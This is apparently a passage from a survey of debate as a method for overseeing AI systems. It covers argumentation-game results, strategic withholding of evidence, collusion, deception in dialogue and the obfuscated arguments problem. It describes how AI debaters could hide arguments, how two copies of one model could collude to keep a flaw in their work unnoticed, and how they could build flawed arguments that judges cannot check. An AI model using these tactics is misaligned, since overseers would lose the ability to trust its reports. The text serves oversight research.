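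Suppose the judge has accepted T after seeing T, A1 and D1, and the only arguments left are A2, D2 and E. The winner depends on how many moves the players have and how many arguments they can add in each move.

| Maximum moves | One argument per move | Any number of arguments per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opponent, with A2 | opponent, with A2 |
| 2 | proponent, with D2 | opponent, with A2 and E together |
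| 3 or more | opponent, with E | opponent, with A2 and E together |

When each move contains one argument, a two-move limit gives the proponent a victory that the full graph doesn't support. The opponent can block D2 in advance if a move can contain more than one argument.

Prakken proves a result about games with no limit on length, where players draw on a fixed set of arguments and may add any number of them but must include all the attacks among them. If we rank accepted above undecided and undecided above rejected, his result implies that the opponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis ranks lower in the full graph than at the start. If it ranks lower, the opponent can win by adding every argument at once. Otherwise, the proponent can answer any successful attack by adding all the remaining arguments.

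Players must include every attack because otherwise the debate's verdict could differ from the verdict on the full graph. Suppose the survey E doesn't exist, so T stands in the full graph. If the opponent could add A2 and D2 together but omit D2's attack on A2, the proponent would have no arguments left to add and would lose.

In some settings, an institution can limit which arguments can be used. A judge can rule evidence or arguments inadmissible, and the police fraud system uses only a fixed list of facts. An AI debate about a research paper has no such list. A cap on the number or length of statements limits how much the debaters can say, but not which arguments they can choose.

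### Real arguments cannot attack at will

The main objection to the one-argument theorem is that N may not exist. An argument's premises and reasoning determine what it attacks. Prakken, in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics* (2023), tests the theorem in ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules. Axioms can't be attacked but other premises can, and the conclusions of strict rules always follow, while other rules allow exceptions.

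Prakken finds several ways for enforcement to fail. Applied to the bridge, they look like this:

- **An objection may be unattackable.** If the measured shift and the official limit are both axioms, it follows by arithmetic that the bearing is beyond its limit. No N can attack that.
- **The necessary replies may contradict each other.** Perhaps the only answer to the girder objection is that the crew spent Monday on the north side, and the only answer to the bearing objection is that it spent Monday on the south side.
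- **A reply may revive another objection.** A claim that the sensor logs are worthless defeats A2, but those logs may also have been the only answer to a worry about the deck.
- **A reply may bring an objection with it.** If a crew has just replaced the bearing, the old reading no longer matters. But a rule may say that a bridge with a new bearing needs a load test before it reopens, which gives the opponent a new argument.

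In each case, Prakken shows that an enforcement that the abstract theorem guarantees may not exist. He also shows that enforcement succeeds under the grounded rule if the available new arguments include some that defeat every attacker of the chosen set, and nothing in the expanded graph, including any further arguments that come with them, defeats them.

How much protection this gives depends on what counts as an argument. Prakken considers the case where every statement has a strict rule that lets a debater assert it without any premises. In that case, a debater can again get any argument accepted, unless it has an attacker that nobody can attack or that cannot be defeated without defeating the argument too. For example, the case for reopening the bridge and an objection to it might rest on the same survey and have no other weak point, so discrediting the survey would defeat both.

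Prakken notes that online debates may leave participants completely free to choose their rules. A debate between language models could come close to this, since a model can state any objection in fluent prose. The judge would then have to limit new arguments by recognising when a supposed attack fails. In the abstract theory, each attack is simply given. If the judge accepts bad attacks, the debate is again one that the last speaker wins.

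A debater can also choose replies that leave less to attack. Prakken's 2024 paper counts the points where an opponent could challenge an argument. An argument that infers q from one ordinary premise, using a rule that allows exceptions, has three: the premise, the rule's application and the conclusion. A second premise adds a fourth. If two replies defeat A2 equally well, the proponent should prefer one that nobody can attack.

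### Adding statements instead of arguments

In *Enforcing Sets of Formulas in Structured Argumentation* (2021), Borg and Bex let debaters add statements instead of individual arguments. Every argument that follows from the enlarged set then joins the graph. For example, adding r to a set that contains p brings in arguments for "p and r" and "p or r" as well as for r. The content of arguments determines their attacks, so a new statement can never create an attack between two old arguments, which makes every expansion normal.

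Under the grounded rule, the last speaker can undo the acceptance of a statement without getting the opposite statement accepted. Suppose the only statement so far is that the bearing is within its limit, and the rule accepts it. The opponent then states that the bearing is beyond its limit. The two statements attack each other, so the rule now accepts neither.

The proponent also cannot restore the original verdict by adding more statements. Borg and Bex study settings where contradictions work much as in classical logic and no statement outranks another. They prove that the grounded rule accepts only arguments whose premises belong to every largest consistent set of the available statements. Some of those sets contain the claim that the bearing is within its limit, and others contain its denial. No further statement can change this, so neither claim can become accepted. Either side in such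 a debate can therefore force a permanent draw by contradicting the other.

Ranking the statements by strength can break the draw. If the statement that the bearing is beyond its limit ranks strictly higher than the earlier statement, it defeats the earlier one and can't be defeated by it. The verdict then reverses because the new evidence is stronger, regardless of who spoke last. But in an AI debate, the judge would have to supply the ranking by comparing evidence that may be too hard to assess without help.

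## Debaters who withhold arguments they know

In the full bridge graph, T fails because the survey by hand (E) defeats the claim that the sensor was faulty (D2). If the only debater who knows about the survey is the one defending T, that debater does better by not mentioning it. The judge could then read every argument either side states and still reach the wrong verdict.

### Argumentation mechanism design

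Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by truthfully reporting what they know. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to attack graphs. In their model, each agent privately holds a set of arguments, and all agents choose at the same time which ones to reveal. The judge pools the revealed arguments, includes every attack among them, and applies the grounded rule. The target is the verdict the judge would reach if every agent revealed everything, which is the full-graph verdict as long as the agents together know every relevant argument.

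The mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better by withholding arguments, whatever the others reveal. An agent then doesn't need to guess what the others know.

Rahwan and Larson assume that agents cannot invent arguments, because a verifier would catch them, much as a court punishes perjury. They consider hiding an argument more insidious, since it is almost impossible to detect in practice.

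### The hidden survey

Suppose the supporter of T knows T, D1, D2 and E, while the opponent knows only the two objections, A1 (the cracked girder) and A2 (the shifted bearing). The opponent reveals both. The supporter's main options are:

| Supporter reveals | Verdict on T | Supporter's accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| T, D1, D2, E | reject | D1, E |
| T, D1, D2 | accept | T, D1, D2 |
| T, D1, E | reject | D1, E |

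The supporter wins just by hiding E. The judge has applied the rule correctly, and the opponent has said everything it could. The assumption that the honest debater wins fails here because the debater on the correct side has no reply to D2, so it could not have won by playing better.

The incentive to withhold arguments comes from *indirect defeat*, which Cayrol and colleagues studied as indirect attack. E is an odd number of attacks away from T. It defeats D2, which frees A2 to defeat T. D1 and D2 are an even number of attacks away, so revealing them can only help T.

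If the opponent also knows E, the supporter no longer gains by withholding it. The opponent reveals E because it protects A2, so the pooled graph is the full graph and the judge rejects T whatever the supporter hides.

The opponent also has an incentive to withhold an argument. If only the opponent knew that a crew had replaced the girder, it would raise A1 and withhold D1.

### When revealing everything is the best strategy

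Rahwan and Larson study agents who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, as in political campaigns, where a speaker loses face whenever an argument fails. They prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent holds two arguments of which one indirectly defeats the other, even through a chain of attacks that includes other agents' arguments. The supporter of T does hold two such arguments, and the table shows that a supporter with this goal would also hide E, because that raises the number of its arguments accepted from two to three.

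They also claim the converse, that no agent has such a pair if the mechanism is strategy-proof. But their proof considers only one graph in which hiding an argument helps, and in other graphs it doesn't. Suppose the supporter also knows N, the claim that the bearing's official limit is out of date, and nobody can answer it. E still indirectly defeats T, but N defeats A2 without any help from D2. The supporter gets four arguments accepted whether or not it hides E, and it can never get all five accepted because E attacks D2. The condition is therefore sufficient for strategy-proofness but not necessary.

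A debater usually cares about one conclusion more than about its tally of accepted arguments. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, therefore give each agent a single *focal argument* that it wants accepted. Its other arguments matter only as means to that end. They prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when the following holds for every agent, whatever the others reveal:

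- If the focal argument fails when the agent reveals everything, it also fails when the agent hides any of its arguments.

This does little more than restate the definition of strategy-proofness, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to apply. They add a condition that one can check on the graph. Revealing everything is the best strategy if no agent holds an argument that indirectly defeats its own focal argument. To prove this, they let the agent reveal its arguments one at a time, starting with the focal one. A new argument can overturn an accepted one only by indirectly defeating it, so none of the agent's later arguments can overturn its focal argument.

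This test is also sufficient but not necessary, as the example with N shows. It is easier to pass than the 2008 condition, because an agent may hold arguments that defeat each other as long as none of them indirectly defeats the focal argument. An agent can still fail it without noticing. If the supporter knew only T and E, it would see no conflict between them until others mentioned the sensor reading and the sensor's fault.

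Rahwan and colleagues then let agents lie by stating arguments they don't have. The exact condition is the same, except that the focal argument must also fail when the agent replaces its own arguments with any others in the graph. The test on the graph now has two parts:

1. No agent holds an argument that indirectly defeats its focal argument.
2. No argument outside an agent's own set *indirectly defends* its focal argument, meaning that no chain with an even number of attacks leads from one to the other.

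The second part of the test is very demanding. Any reply to an objection is two attacks away from the thesis, so the supporter has a reason to lie whenever it can invent a reply. For example, if the sensor had worked properly, the supporter would gain by claiming that it was faulty. Language models can invent replies easily, so this part will rarely hold in AI debate unless somebody checks the debaters' claims.

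### How much the other debater has to know

In a debate over one thesis, anything that hurts one side helps the other. So it is enough for the debater favoured by the full-graph verdict to know the right arguments, even if it doesn't know every argument.

Suppose this debater knows the accepted arguments in one certificate. For the rejection of T, these are A2 and E. If the opponent states both, the judge rejects T no matter what the supporter reveals or hides. The same holds for any certificate, because hiding arguments can only remove attacks on its members. It also holds in a single-path debate, where the certificate contains a reply for every turn.

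A hidden argument can therefore change the verdict only if the favoured debater has no complete certificate without it. In the bridge example, every certificate for rejecting T contains E, so the supporter changes the verdict by withholding E. If the opponent had known about a second survey with the same figure, hiding the first would not have changed the verdict.

### Choosing what to say when arguments are private

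Real debaters take turns, and what one of them says can give the other a new argument. In *strategic argumentation*, two players each start with private arguments. On each turn, a player must put the thesis in the state they want by adding some of these arguments to a common pool, or lose the game. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) treats hiding arguments as inherent in such contests, whereas Rahwan and colleagues try to remove the reason to hide them.

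One of their examples is a murder case. The suspect's identity card is found near the scene, and he says that somebody stole it. Later, as an alibi, he says that he was at a certain facility. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card. The prosecutor could raise this objection only after the suspect's second statement.

No simple rule determines how much a player should disclose. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) gives two small examples, one favouring less disclosure and the other more. To put the first in terms of the bridge, suppose the supporter can argue that the new girder is sound either because the crew signed it off or because an invoice shows that the crew welded it. The opponent knows that welds made in frost are weak, and everyone knows there was frost that week. The supporter wins by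 citing only the sign-off, because the opponent has no evidence of welding unless the supporter produces the invoice.

Now suppose everyone already knows about the welding. If the supporter cites only the sign-off, the objection about frost now defeats it. The supporter needs to add that the crew always heats its welds, so this time saying more is better.

They prove that choosing what to disclose is NP-complete in general, even in a logic where working out the consequences of a given set of rules takes only linear time. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, proves the same for both sides of a debate on attack graphs under the grounded rule. Checking whether one selection of arguments works is easy, but there may be exponentially many selections to consider.

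### Collusion and espionage

Maher also considers players who break the rules. In *collusion*, the two players agree who will win and try to make the debate look normal. In *espionage*, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. He calls a game *resistant* if exploiting the corruption is computationally harder than playing the game, under the standard assumption that the relevant complexity classes differ.

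| Task under the grounded rule | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check that a chosen move works | P |
| Find a move that works | NP-complete |
| Collude: find a legal sequence of moves that the chosen player wins | Σ₂-complete |
| Spy: find a plan that beats every reply | PSPACE-complete |

The grounded rule is therefore resistant to both espionage and collusion. Under the stable rule, which can allow several acceptable sets of arguments, Maher found resistance to espionage but only partial resistance to collusion. The game was resistant to collusion if the supporter wanted the thesis to be in most of the stable sets, but not if the supporter wanted it in all of them or in at least one.

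In *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2020) corrected this model because it allowed obvious collusion. His example fits the bridge if we ignore the girder and suppose that the opponent knows A2, E and a further argument G, that the surveyor's gauge was faulty:

```
G → E → D2 → A2 → T
```

In normal play, the supporter states T, the opponent replies with A2, the supporter replies with D2, and the opponent replies with E, which the supporter cannot answer. To lose on purpose, the opponent states A2 and G together. G defeats E in advance, so the opponent has no answer to D2. The 2016 rules permitted this because they required only that a player make a move whenever one was available.

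Maher's new rule requires every move to be *minimal*, meaning that the player could not have left out any part of it and still achieved the move's aim. He proves that this never hurts a player who is trying to win, because for every move with surplus arguments there is a minimal move that does at least as well. A rule to use the fewest arguments possible, by contrast, would sometimes force a player into a losing move. Requiring minimal moves makes the game resistant to collusion for every aim he studies under the stable rule. The 2021 survey revises one of the original results. When the aim is at least one stable set, colluding is harder than Maher had thought, and the game is resistant even without the new rule.

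But these results don't guarantee the full-graph verdict. In the example with the faulty gauge, T is accepted on the full graph because G defeats E, which leaves D2 standing. An opponent who plays to win hides G and so produces the wrong verdict, whereas one who loses on purpose produces the right one. Maher calls a player honest if it plays rationally to win without colluding or spying, so an honest player in this sense can still withhold arguments from the judge. His minimality rule would even stop the supporter from volunteering E while answering the objection about the girder.

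No set of rules can expose all collusion. Maher describes a game in which the opponent can choose a winning attack or a losing one. An opponent that picks the losing attack may be colluding, or it may not know what the supporter can say. The same ambiguity arises in the bridge debate if debaters aren't allowed to switch lines, because an opponent that starts with A1 instead of A2 might be losing on purpose or making a mistake. Governatori and colleagues' survey concludes that collusion appears to be detectable only when every permitted way of playing leads to the same winner.

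Computational difficulty is also weak protection in a short debate. The results concern the worst case as graphs grow, and two colluding debaters could easily plan a few moves about a bridge. The opponent could just leave out A2. This breaks the rule that a player must move if it can, but an auditor can enforce that rule only by looking at the opponent's private arguments, because the transcript would be the same if the opponent had never heard of A2.

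### When a hidden argument escapes detection

A debater may suspect that the other side is hiding something. Takahashi and Yokohama (2016), in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, model this by giving each debater two graphs, one of the arguments it knows and one of the arguments it thinks the other side knows. A speaker deceives by stating an argument that is not accepted in its own graph. The statement is suspicious if it is also not accepted in the listener's graph of what the speaker knows.

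A listener can challenge a suspicious statement by naming the argument that the speaker seems to be hiding. The speaker must answer at once with a counterargument. If it has none, the dialogue ends and the speaker counts as dishonest. Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker whose statement was honest can always answer the challenge honestly.

A deceptive speaker can sometimes clear itself of suspicion too. Their result covers cases where the speaker's relevant arguments form a tree. The speaker can clear itself if it has a line of defence with a reply to every challenge that is possible given what the listener thinks the speaker knows, including challenges that its later statements provoke. For example, suppose the supporter states D2 while hiding the survey. When the opponent challenges it, the supporter replies that the surveyor's gauge was faulty, although it knows that the gauge passed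 a test that morning. If the opponent hasn't heard about the test, the suspicion disappears.

In this model, a listener can attribute to the speaker only arguments that the listener also knows. An opponent that suspects the supporter of hiding E could therefore state E itself, and the judge would hear about the survey without having to find the supporter dishonest. If the opponent has never heard of the survey, it cannot challenge D2 on the grounds that the supporter is hiding E. So challenges help to show whether a debater is trustworthy, but they don't reveal an argument that only one side knows.

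### Two copies of one model

Zero-sum reward protects the verdict from withholding only if the favoured debater knows the missing argument, or a certificate that doesn't need it, and is trying to win. Training a model against a copy of itself helps meet these conditions. Quanta Magazine describes the original proposal as a debate between two similar copies of a strong model, which Irving compared to the self-play that improved AI systems at chess and Go. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* says the debaters are usually the same underlying system.

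Two copies learned the same things in training, so if the survey's result was in their training data, either could in principle bring it up. But a model that has since spent a day running experiments has seen failed runs and discarded results that a fresh copy has not. If it then defends its conclusions against that copy, it is in the same position as the supporter who knows about E. The remedy is to give the opponent the same logs, files and tools.

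Debate experiments seldom test what happens when debaters withhold arguments they know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a common set-up in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see. Because both debaters have the text, each can quote whatever the other leaves out.

Having an opponent seems to matter. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models on debates the models had generated against themselves. Language-model judges then answered reading comprehension questions more accurately. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. The paper reports evidence that debate training encourages stronger and more informative arguments. One would expect this if an opponent can punish omissions,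 though it could have other causes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The three pairs that met both conditions showed significant gains over a single adviser, and the other two showed none.

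Even copies with identical information may not argue equally well for both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters make a more persuasive case for the side they believe. If the model wrongly believes that the bridge is safe, the copy arguing against reopening it may make a weaker case even if it knows about the survey. When the model's belief is correct, the same tendency favours the right side.

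Collusion is harder to rule out. Zero-sum reward gives neither copy a reason to lose a debate, but it depends only on what happens inside the game. Governatori and colleagues study collusion because players who argue for a client may have interests of their own. Two copies of one model are likely to share those interests. If the model wanted a flaw in its work to go unnoticed, both copies might avoid mentioning it. They might not need to communicate, since each could predict the other's choice from what it would do itself. Giving both copies the same files doesn't prevent this, or help when the files contain an error that neither copy can find.

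## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that no single path reveals

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the two models. Some of the arguments were *obfuscated*, meaning they had a fatal flaw that neither debater could feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020).

### Debates about physics puzzles

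Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't. To qualify in the later experiments, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Judges were meant to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with a debate.

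The early free-text debates did not meet this goal. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air inside it when defending one claim, but only the ice when defending another. The researchers countered this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved just after the opponent made the claim. The copy has no record of the later rounds, so it can't tailor its definition to them. In debates between humans, a team-mate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

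Under another rule, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim the next round examines. Barnes explained the reasoning in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up those points because exposing the mistake wins them back. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. The rule relies on the debaters' knowledge because the judge could only guess where to look, so it fails if the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either.

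This happened in a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes and so one jet went further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to rule on one small claim, because weighing two large arguments is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

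Barnes and Christiano later concluded that, as far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They based this mainly on their own reading of the arguments, not on a count of how often such arguments fooled judges. Barnes told AXRP that the group had not robustly shown the problem in experiments and that other people need not be convinced. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes obfuscation as having "emerged naturally" in these experiments and suggests that training may drift towards it. The debate about the pipes supports the first point, since Barnes ran into the problem without looking for it, but it is weak evidence about how often models would do the same.

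### A sound argument that looks the same

Barnes and Christiano define obfuscated arguments by comparing them with honest arguments that a judge could not tell apart from them:

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | both debaters know it is wrong | both debaters know it is right |
| Effect of flaws | a few flawed steps make the argument invalid | a few flawed steps would make it invalid |
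| Size | too large to find a flaw by any simple search | too large to find a flaw by random search |
| What the critic can say | each step has a small chance of being wrong | enough steps are wrong, but the critic can't say which |
| Steps that the judge checks | almost always correct | always correct |

The judge can't tell a sound argument from an obfuscated, flawed one unless the honest debater can show that any flaw would have been found. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who vouches for it, and a critic who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere.

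Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how someone could build an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim X, a debater picks a statement B that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater then makes two claims:

1. B implies X.
2. If "B implies X" is true, then X is true.

Together these imply X. Since X is false, exactly one of them is false, claim 1 if B is true and claim 2 if B is false. An opponent who knows that X is false but knows nothing about B has to guess which claim is false.

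The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds, a single false claim has become 1,024 claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

In an ordinary debate, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that an honest debater could plausibly make. The subclaim should be one that is probably true if the disputed answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such steps, the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support the answer easily.

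The prime-counting debate worked because Bob knew the true count for every range, and it can fail in a similar way when he doesn't. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate the rest. Suppose Alice's total is too high by 8 and the range divides into 1,024 short blocks. At each split she spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, so Bob's estimates don't reveal which half is worse. If 8 of the blocks have false counts and Bob chooses at random each time, his chance of reaching a false count is 8 in 1,024, or about 0.8%.

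### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody knew in 2020. But fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so a debater could know that RSA-2048 had factors without being able to name one.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater reports that a test T classifies the number as composite, and supports the test with a proof in two steps:

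1. Lemma L is true.
2. Lemma L implies that T is always right when it classifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks some number X and replies:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false. The example is simpler if those claims cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. The smaller of the two primes lies in that range, so exactly one claim is false. If the honest debater could always tell which half of the range contains the false claim, they could keep halving the range and find the prime after about 1,024 rounds. Choosing the right path through the debate is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

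The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which. If the debate continues, both arguments lead to small claims that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. These claims are always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one they are wrong only in the very rare case where the debate happens to reach a factor.

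Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to produce a factor shows very little. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't verify all of the honest debater's argument. The judge probably could for a proof this short, but that would not help with long honest arguments.

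### How little a few checks reveal

Suppose a structural calculation with 1,000 steps supports the claim that the bridge is safe, and exactly one step is wrong. If the judge checks steps at random without repeats, the chance of finding the flaw is the number of checks divided by 1,000:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 (the end of a single path) | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
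| 500 | 50% |
| 950 | 95% |

If the honest debater has no idea where the flaw is, the most it can say about any step is that the step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), such a debater can do no better than guess at random.

Twenty successful checks are also very weak evidence that the calculation is sound. A sound calculation always passes all of them, and the flawed one does so 98% of the time. A judge who initially thought the calculation was 50% likely to be flawed would lower that probability only to about 49.5%.

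The judge could instead compare how confident the two sides are in each step, but the differences may be too small to use. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments about the physics questions. The trees already had around 30 nodes when less than half expanded, and the largest disagreement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96% confidence. They estimated that the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest debater, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

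The bar is so high because the scoring rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the honest debater gives a true step 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. If the judge is sure the step is true, the honest debater outscores the dishonest one by ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, but if the judge is sure it is false, the honest debater trails by ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7. An unsure judge therefore favours the honest debater only when at least 98.9% confident that the step is true.

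Small doubts about individual steps also add up. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 steps and treats the errors as independent should be only about 55% sure that all 60 are right. An honest argument of that length can therefore look almost as doubtful as a dishonest one.

### A winning path that nobody can find

In the earlier versions of the bridge debate, arguments were missing or withheld. Suppose instead that the calculation is flawed but both debaters have all of it. A load test made the deck sag too far, so both know that the bridge is unsafe.

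| Problem | Bridge example | What would correct the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | nobody has surveyed the bearing by hand | someone carries out the survey |
| Withheld argument | the supporter knows about the survey but doesn't mention it | the opponent gets the supporter's files |
| Obfuscated argument | both sides have the calculation, but neither knows which step is wrong | someone checks enough of the steps |

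An obfuscated argument fails when judged on the full graph, because anyone who checked all 1,000 steps would find the error and reject the calculation. Buhl and colleagues point out that judging every path would expose such an argument, but a debate between models with limited computing power might not.

The opponent also has a winning strategy of disputing whichever claim leads towards the wrong step, so by backward induction the debate has the right value at the start. But finding the strategy requires knowing where the error is. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. In an obfuscated argument, a winning reply exists but the honest debater can't find it, so only half of the honest-debater-wins assumption holds.

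The opponent could cite the load test directly. But if the analysis of the test is also long, the supporter can reply that it must contain an error somewhere, and the judge again has two large arguments and no way to choose between them.

### Debaters with polynomial computation

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could establish any answer supported by an argument whose every step a person can understand, even if the argument is exponentially long. They knew that real models would have limited computing power, but thought a model's internal representations might let it find its way through such an argument. They now consider this too optimistic. In their complexity-theoretic analogy, if the debaters can do only polynomial computation, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

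MA (Merlin–Arthur) is the class of problems for which Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it, with no opponent and no further rounds. It is like NP, except that Arthur may use random choices and has a small chance of error. Researchers generally believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

The reasoning behind the limit is informal. If flaws can be anywhere, the honest debater can reliably find one only by searching the whole argument, so the argument must fit within the debater's computing budget. But then the debater could also write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate human judgment could check each step, so following a single path would no longer make longer arguments trustworthy.

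Barnes and Christiano describe two exceptions to the need to search the whole argument. An argument may be so small that the debaters would find a single flaw, or so robust that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. In the second case, a random search has a reasonable chance of finding a flaw, and later debate protocols build on this. The claim that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion is not robust, because one bad paper among the 50 would end the majority. Li and colleagues note that the opponent would have to check all 50.

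The limit matters outside complexity theory because experts often know things they can't easily prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could support in a reasonable time with an argument a layperson can verify step by step. For example, a physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that arguments about energy tend to be more reliable than arguments about forces. To defend this in a debate, the physicist would have to claim that the pattern held in each half of those problems, then keep splitting whichever half the opponent disputed. A debater is unlikely to remember how each case turned out, as Barnes told AXRP, so the honest side can't justify something it has good reason to believe.

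### Proposed remedies

Honest arguments can share features that might otherwise help a judge identify obfuscated ones. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, so a judge might penalise any mismatch. But Barnes and Christiano argue that honest debaters also have to present arguments that differ from their own reasoning, because they must spell out steps that they skipped by intuition. Obfuscated arguments are also long, and a single error can invalidate them, but the partial trees show that this can be true of honest arguments too.

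The judge could also treat the failure to find a flaw as evidence that there isn't one. This works for the primality proof because the judge can understand why an error in it would be easy to find. For a harder subject, the debater has to convince the judge that an error would be easy to find, and its reasons may again come from experience that it can't explain. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years, so the failure of competent critics to find a mistake is not always strong evidence.

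A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply agreed this was the obvious next step but raised the same difficulty. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to justify that feeling step by step. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah suggested that methods for making AI systems robust might help, but he gave no details and was unsure whether the problem would arise in practice.

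The rules already let a debater express that one of two claims is wrong. In the RSA example, the honest debater can give the claim about factors below X a 50% chance of being true, and the claim about factors above X a 0% chance if the first claim is true. This prevents the dishonest debater from gaining an advantage by treating the two claims as unrelated, but it doesn't show which claim to examine next.

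Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could point to an unsupported sentence, and the opponent would have to quote its support. The reply was that this is close to how debate might run in practice, but works only if the debaters can write down the whole argument. The proposal therefore stays within MA.

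In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored a way to test whether a debater can solve the subproblems it claims to have solved. Suppose Alice says that a large number has no factors in any of a thousand intervals. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy makes the same claims about Bob's number, he can expose any false one because he knows the factors. This works only if Bob can create problems with a planted solution and Alice cannot distinguish them from the real ones.

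Bob can't plant a solution in some problems. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into an output and is very hard to reverse. If Bob may choose the output, he can pick an input, compute its hash, and ask Alice for an input with that hash. But if the puzzle fixes the output in advance, he must first solve the hard problem of finding a matching input. A commenter also objected that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if one could show that the planted problems and the original were similarly difficult, and nobody knew how to state that condition usefully.

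The judge could also decline to rule. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates that can end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing case. This stops an obfuscated argument from winning, but it may still let a dishonest debater force a draw. Barnes told AXRP that forced draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a method is unusable if its debates always end in a draw.

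## Debate rules for debaters who cannot locate the flaw

Researchers have proposed two sets of debate rules to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the debaters write out the whole argument, and an honest opponent finds the flaw by checking it from start to finish. In *prover-estimator debate*, they leave most of the argument unwritten, and the honest opponent can win without knowing where the flaw is.

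### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give these rules for two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice writes out every step of the argument for her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge reads only that step and those results. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

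In the 1,000-step calculation about the bridge, Bob might name step 412, which multiplies a load from step 90 by a length from step 305. The judge looks up the two numbers and checks the product.

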